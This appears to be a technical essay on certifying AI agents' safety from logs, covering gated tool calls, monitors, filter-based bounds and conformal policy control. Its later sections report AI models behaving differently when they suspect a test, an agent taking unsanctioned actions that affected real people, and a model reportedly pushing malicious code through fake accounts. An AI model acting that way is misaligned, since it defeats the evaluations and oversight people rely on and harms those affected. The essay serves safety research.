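Suppose an assistant has a clean log of 1,000 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 0.30% on its unsafe rate. The developer then switches to a new model that behaves the same except that it always answers questions about medicines unsafely. These questions make up 2% of traffic, so the new unsafe rate is at least 2%. The old log can't show this fault because it contains only the old model's outputs. A clean log of a million old episodes would lower the old model's bound to 0.0003%, but it couldn't show the fault either.

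Some changes leave more of the log usable. A filter that only withholds outputs doesn't alter them, so a developer can use one log to certify any of several thresholds. Certification is harder when the system continues after applying the new rule. For instance, if it retries withheld requests, the extra answers can raise the unsafe rate, and a log with one attempt per request doesn't contain those answers.

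### Replaying a log to the first difference

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies which parts of an old log can still be used after a system changes. Its main example is a coding agent with a monitor, a second model that scores the risk of each tool call. The current system runs every call regardless of its score, and the developer wants to add a gate that blocks calls scoring above 0.94.

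One made-up episode has four calls, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The gate would allow the first two and block the third, so the old and new rules first differ at the third call. Up to that point, the log also describes what the agent would do with the gate in place. Replaying every logged episode in this way sorts them into three groups:

- In agreeing episodes, no call scores above 0.94. The two rules act alike throughout, so the logged outcome still counts.
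- In stopped episodes, the gate ends the run at the blocked call. The old log contains no such stops, so the developer has to declare how to count one. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task, keep any harm done before the stop, and add none afterwards.
- In continuing episodes, the gate refuses the call and lets the agent try again. The agent then reads a refusal that appears nowhere in the log. The developer has to find similar logged cases, run the agent again from that point, or allow for both the best and the worst outcome.

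Replay relies on two assumptions that can't be confirmed from the log. The first, invariance, is that nothing changes except what the developer meant to change. It fails if, for example, a provider updates the model behind an unchanged name. The second, no anticipation, is that knowing about the gate doesn't change how the agent behaves before the gate acts. Zhao and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by announcing the gate in the agent's prompt. The gate then stopped 45% of 400 episodes, compared with 38% when the agent attempted the same tasks without the announcement.

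The harm rate also depends on how stopped episodes are counted. In one test, replaying 1,000 logged episodes with a stopping gate predicted harm in 3.9% of them, and 1,000 live episodes with the gate gave 3.0%. The prediction counted 372 of the logged episodes as harmless because the gate would have stopped the agent before it did any harm. If someone else took over those tasks and caused harm in one out of six, the predicted rate would be about 10%.

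### When the harm happened

Suppose the log of the four-call episode records that harm occurred but not which call caused it. The gate would have prevented the harm if the fourth call caused it, but would have acted too late if the second call did. An auditor therefore has to count the episode as harmful.

On a log of 300 episodes, this raised the number of harmful episodes under the stopping gate from 12 to 37 and the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound from 6.4% to 15.9%. With 1,000 episodes, the bound still rose from 5.1% to 11.1%, because a larger log reduces the sampling margin but doesn't show when the harm occurred. The missing timing mattered much less for an airline booking agent, where the gate prevented little harm anyway and the bound rose only from 48.7% to 51.1%.

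### Two gates that the log could not decide

The largest experiment by Zhao and colleagues used 7,200 logged episodes of an agent working on command-line tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Harm meant breaking the sandbox's written policy. They considered two gates that refuse risky calls and allow up to two retries. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if 95% bounds put the harm rate at 25% at most and the task success rate at 37% at least.

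| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Logged episodes in which the gate blocks a call | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, with unresolved episodes rerun | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision with reruns, and in live runs | Decline | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either gate. The lower end of each range holds if the agent gives up after a refusal, and the upper end holds if it causes harm whenever it gets another turn. A log ten times as long would leave the ranges about as wide, because it would still contain no refusals.

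Zhao and colleagues reran only the unresolved episodes. They had saved a copy of the sandbox before every high-scoring call, so they could restore it at the first blocked call, refuse the call, and let the agent continue. For the strict gate, 1,140 of 7,200 episodes (15.8%) were harmful: 387 agreeing episodes, 23 in which the block came at the last step, and 730 reruns.

The shortcut of counting each refusal as a stop gives harm rates of 24.4% and 10.0%. Relying on the first figure would have meant approving the lenient gate, which the live runs showed to be too harmful.

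The reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test that could decide both gates. Zhao and colleagues sized that live test afterwards, choosing the smallest one that gave the right decisions in at least 90% of random subsets. If the calls used to collect the log are counted too, the live test would have needed only about half as many calls as the log and reruns together, so the method saves calls only for a developer who already has a suitable log.

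The method needs saved copies of the sandbox, so an ordinary log would not work. In this experiment the copies took up 441 GB. Many were unnecessary, because the first call that a fixed-threshold gate blocks always scores higher than every call before it. Saving copies only at calls that set a new high score would have reduced the total to 173 GB.

The reruns underestimated harm in all four settings tested, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. An error of 0.8 points is small compared with a limit of 25%, but large compared with a target of 1%. One possible cause is that the checks compared only files and missed other differences between restored and live sandboxes. If a share m of episodes needs rerunning, and the restored runs are within a total variation distance γ of live ones, the error in the harm rate is at most mγ. For a system with a true rate of 0.5%, a target of 1% and m = 41%, γ must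 be below 1.2%. Otherwise no number of reruns can reliably certify the system.

### Replacing the model

A new model's output usually differs from the old one's at the first call, so replay has no matching steps to reuse. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of them. The old model reproduced all 99, but it reproduced only two after a change in the software that runs its calculations and one after a change in numerical precision.

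The developer has to run the new model from the beginning, which amounts to collecting a new log. The new model could write different commands and still be just as safe as the old one.

Connecting two agents also creates a new system. In another experiment, a second agent took over a first agent's unfinished work. The second agent broke the policy in 11.5% of these relays, compared with 17.8% when it started from a clean sandbox, so separate testing overstated its risk. But both agents broke the policy in 8.5% of relays, more than the 2.0% predicted by multiplying their separate rates.

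### Bounds for any model behind a filter

A developer can avoid predicting what a new model will do by assuming it will behave as badly as possible. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) place a filter between the agent and its environment and use logs to learn how the environment responds. These logs can still apply after the model changes because, for example, a file system carries out a "delete" command the same way whichever model sends it.

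The developer first describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write files or is inside a protected folder. These facts define a state s. The filter lists the types of action a that it permits in each state, always including a halt that hands control to a person. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps is

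V_k(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′), over all permitted actions a,

where the sum runs over the next states s′. V is always 1 in an unsafe state, and with no steps left it is 0 in every other state. Taking the maximum covers every model, including one that is trying to cause harm.

P is unknown, so the method replaces it at each step with the most dangerous probabilities consistent with the log. With probability at least 1 − δ over the log, the resulting risk bound holds for every model behind the filter. This is a PAC guarantee, and a developer can replace the model without recomputing the bound.

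The guarantee can require very long logs. Suppose there are 20 state-action combinations, δ is 5%, and one type of call has caused no harm in 10,000 logged uses. If the only possible outcomes are "harmless" and "unsafe", the formula still gives an upper bound of 1.8% on that call's unsafe probability. An agent that may make ten such calls has a risk of up to 17%. Lowering this ten-call bound to 1% would take about 3.3 million logged calls. Like Hoeffding's bound, which it resembles, the formula is loose for rare failures. For two outcomes, Clopper and Pearson's rule with the same division of δ would need only about 6,000 calls.

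The log must also cover the actions the new model is likely to take. If the old agent rarely used some tool, the method assumes the worst possible outcome for that tool, and the filter may have to forbid it. The developer also has to list every possible outcome of each action, because leaving one out breaks the guarantee.

The chosen facts must also capture everything relevant about the past. If the filter does not distinguish two histories whose outcome probabilities differ by a total of η, the bound increases by up to Tη/2 over T steps. With 20 steps and η = 1%, the increase is up to ten percentage points.

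Baheri and Wei tested a filter built from the logs of a scripted agent. With the filter in place, seven controllers, six of them based on open-weight language models, reached no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. The approach suits harms that depend on the action and the state of the environment, such as deleted files or unauthorised payments. It doesn't suit an assistant that might explain a scam, because that harm depends on the wording. A filter that permits free text would also permit the most harmful text, so the worst-case bound would be close to 100%.

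### Keeping a new model close to an old one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the new model instead of assuming the worst about it. The method starts from an old model that is already safe enough and a log of its outputs. A policy here is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses its outputs. The developer can calculate these probabilities for both models, so they know how much more often the new one would give each logged output.

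The method caps that ratio. If the old model gives answer a to request x with probability π₀(a | x) and the new one with probability π(a | x), the combined system uses probabilities proportional to

min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

Suppose the old model gives a cautious answer 98% of the time and a detailed one 2% of the time, while the new model gives the cautious answer 40% of the time and the detailed one 60%. With β = 5, the cap lowers the detailed answer's probability from 60% to 10%, five times the old model's 2%, and leaves the cautious answer at 40%. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 80% for the cautious answer and 20% for the detailed one. A very small β reproduces the old model, and a very large one reproduces the new model.

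To choose β, the developer weights each logged loss by how much more or less probable the combined system makes that answer. As in conformal risk control, the calculation also includes an unseen episode with the worst possible loss. The developer starts with a small β and raises it as long as the weighted average stays at or below α.

The unseen episode limits how much the new system can differ from the logged one. If the log has 1,000 episodes whose weights average 1, and the unseen episode has the largest possible weight w, the worst-case term is w/(1,000 + w). Even if the log has no failures, a 1% target then requires w to be at most about 10. This limit is restrictive for long outputs, because a new model that makes each word piece of a 100-piece answer 10% more probable makes the whole answer about 13,800 times as probable.

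The guarantee is marginal, and it can exceed the target slightly. The expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single episode. With yes-or-no losses, a 1% target and ε = 1%, the limit is 1.99%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but the published experiments estimate them because the exact calculation takes too long.

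Prinster and colleagues assume that the requests stay the same and that the old model's true risk is at most α. A developer would first have to establish that bound on risk, for example with an ordinary certificate. In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of a molecule-design problem. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints. The method controlled this rate, but the settings that improved the results allowed violation rates above 60%, so the test provides little evidence about targets near 1%. Their medical question-answering experiment filtered claims from a fixed model's answers, so it didn't test a change of model.

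### Behaviour that depends on being assessed

An unmodified system's conduct can also change after testing if it behaves differently when assessed. Suppose assistant A is unsafe in 0.1% of episodes everywhere, while assistant B is unsafe in 0.1% of test episodes and 5% of real ones. Any given test log is equally probable for both, so nobody can tell from the log which assistant produced it. A bound on later conduct that holds for B with 95% confidence must be at least 5% for at least 95% of test logs, whichever assistant produced them. The same argument applies to any rate B might have in real use, so only a bound of 100% is safe without further assumptions.

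*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers certification that is final, with no inspection of the system afterwards. It proves in general that no test that usually certifies safe systems can rule out an adversary who keeps the system's behaviour indistinguishable from that of a safe system until it passes.

Current models often suspect that they are in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the same share applied to a clean log of 1,000 test episodes, only 40 would show no sign of suspicion. Counting only those would raise the upper bound from 0.30% to 7.2%, assuming that the 40 are representative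 and that the model had no unspoken suspicions.

Recognising a test doesn't invalidate the log unless the model also acts differently. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) separates whether a model recognises a test from whether that changes its behaviour. According to Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

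An unsafe test episode can count against a system even where a safe one gives little reassurance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test of the earlier Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

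Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either better training or greater awareness of being tested could explain the improvement, and a log of good behaviour in tests is consistent with both.

The same problem affects broader judgements of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, partly because experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

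METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions.

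### Logs of real use

One remedy is to sample episodes from real use instead of tests. If reviewers choose the episodes at random, and the system can't detect which ones they will read, it can't adjust its behaviour for the review. A random sample of 1,000 episodes with no unsafe outputs then gives a valid 0.30% bound for the period it covers, however well the system recognises artificial tests.

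This answers much of the objection for common failures in a system already in use. It can't certify a system before release, because no real episodes exist yet. A developer could start with a small pilot in which a person approves every action, but the system may detect the approvals and behave differently once they end.

Real logs can also miss behaviour that depends on a rare opportunity. If a system misbehaves only in a situation that arises once in 10,000 episodes, a random sample of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of missing it. The 0.30% bound is still correct, but one such failure could be far worse than the harms the bound usually covers.

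If sampling continues after certification, a system that changes its behaviour risks detection for as long as the change lasts. Harm can still occur first. In the earlier monitoring example, the unsafe rate jumped to 10% and the system produced about 41 unsafe outputs before the alarm. Reviewing 5% of episodes gives only a 5% chance of finding a single irreversible action, and only after it has happened. Preventing such an action requires a control that acts beforehand, such as a gate on tool calls.

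Sampling and gates both depend on recognising unsafe behaviour, which may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, tracked the properties of AI agents that allow monitors to detect unsafe behaviour. Many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If a monitor labels a harmful episode as safe, the count of unsafe episodes will omit it, even when the sample comes from real use.
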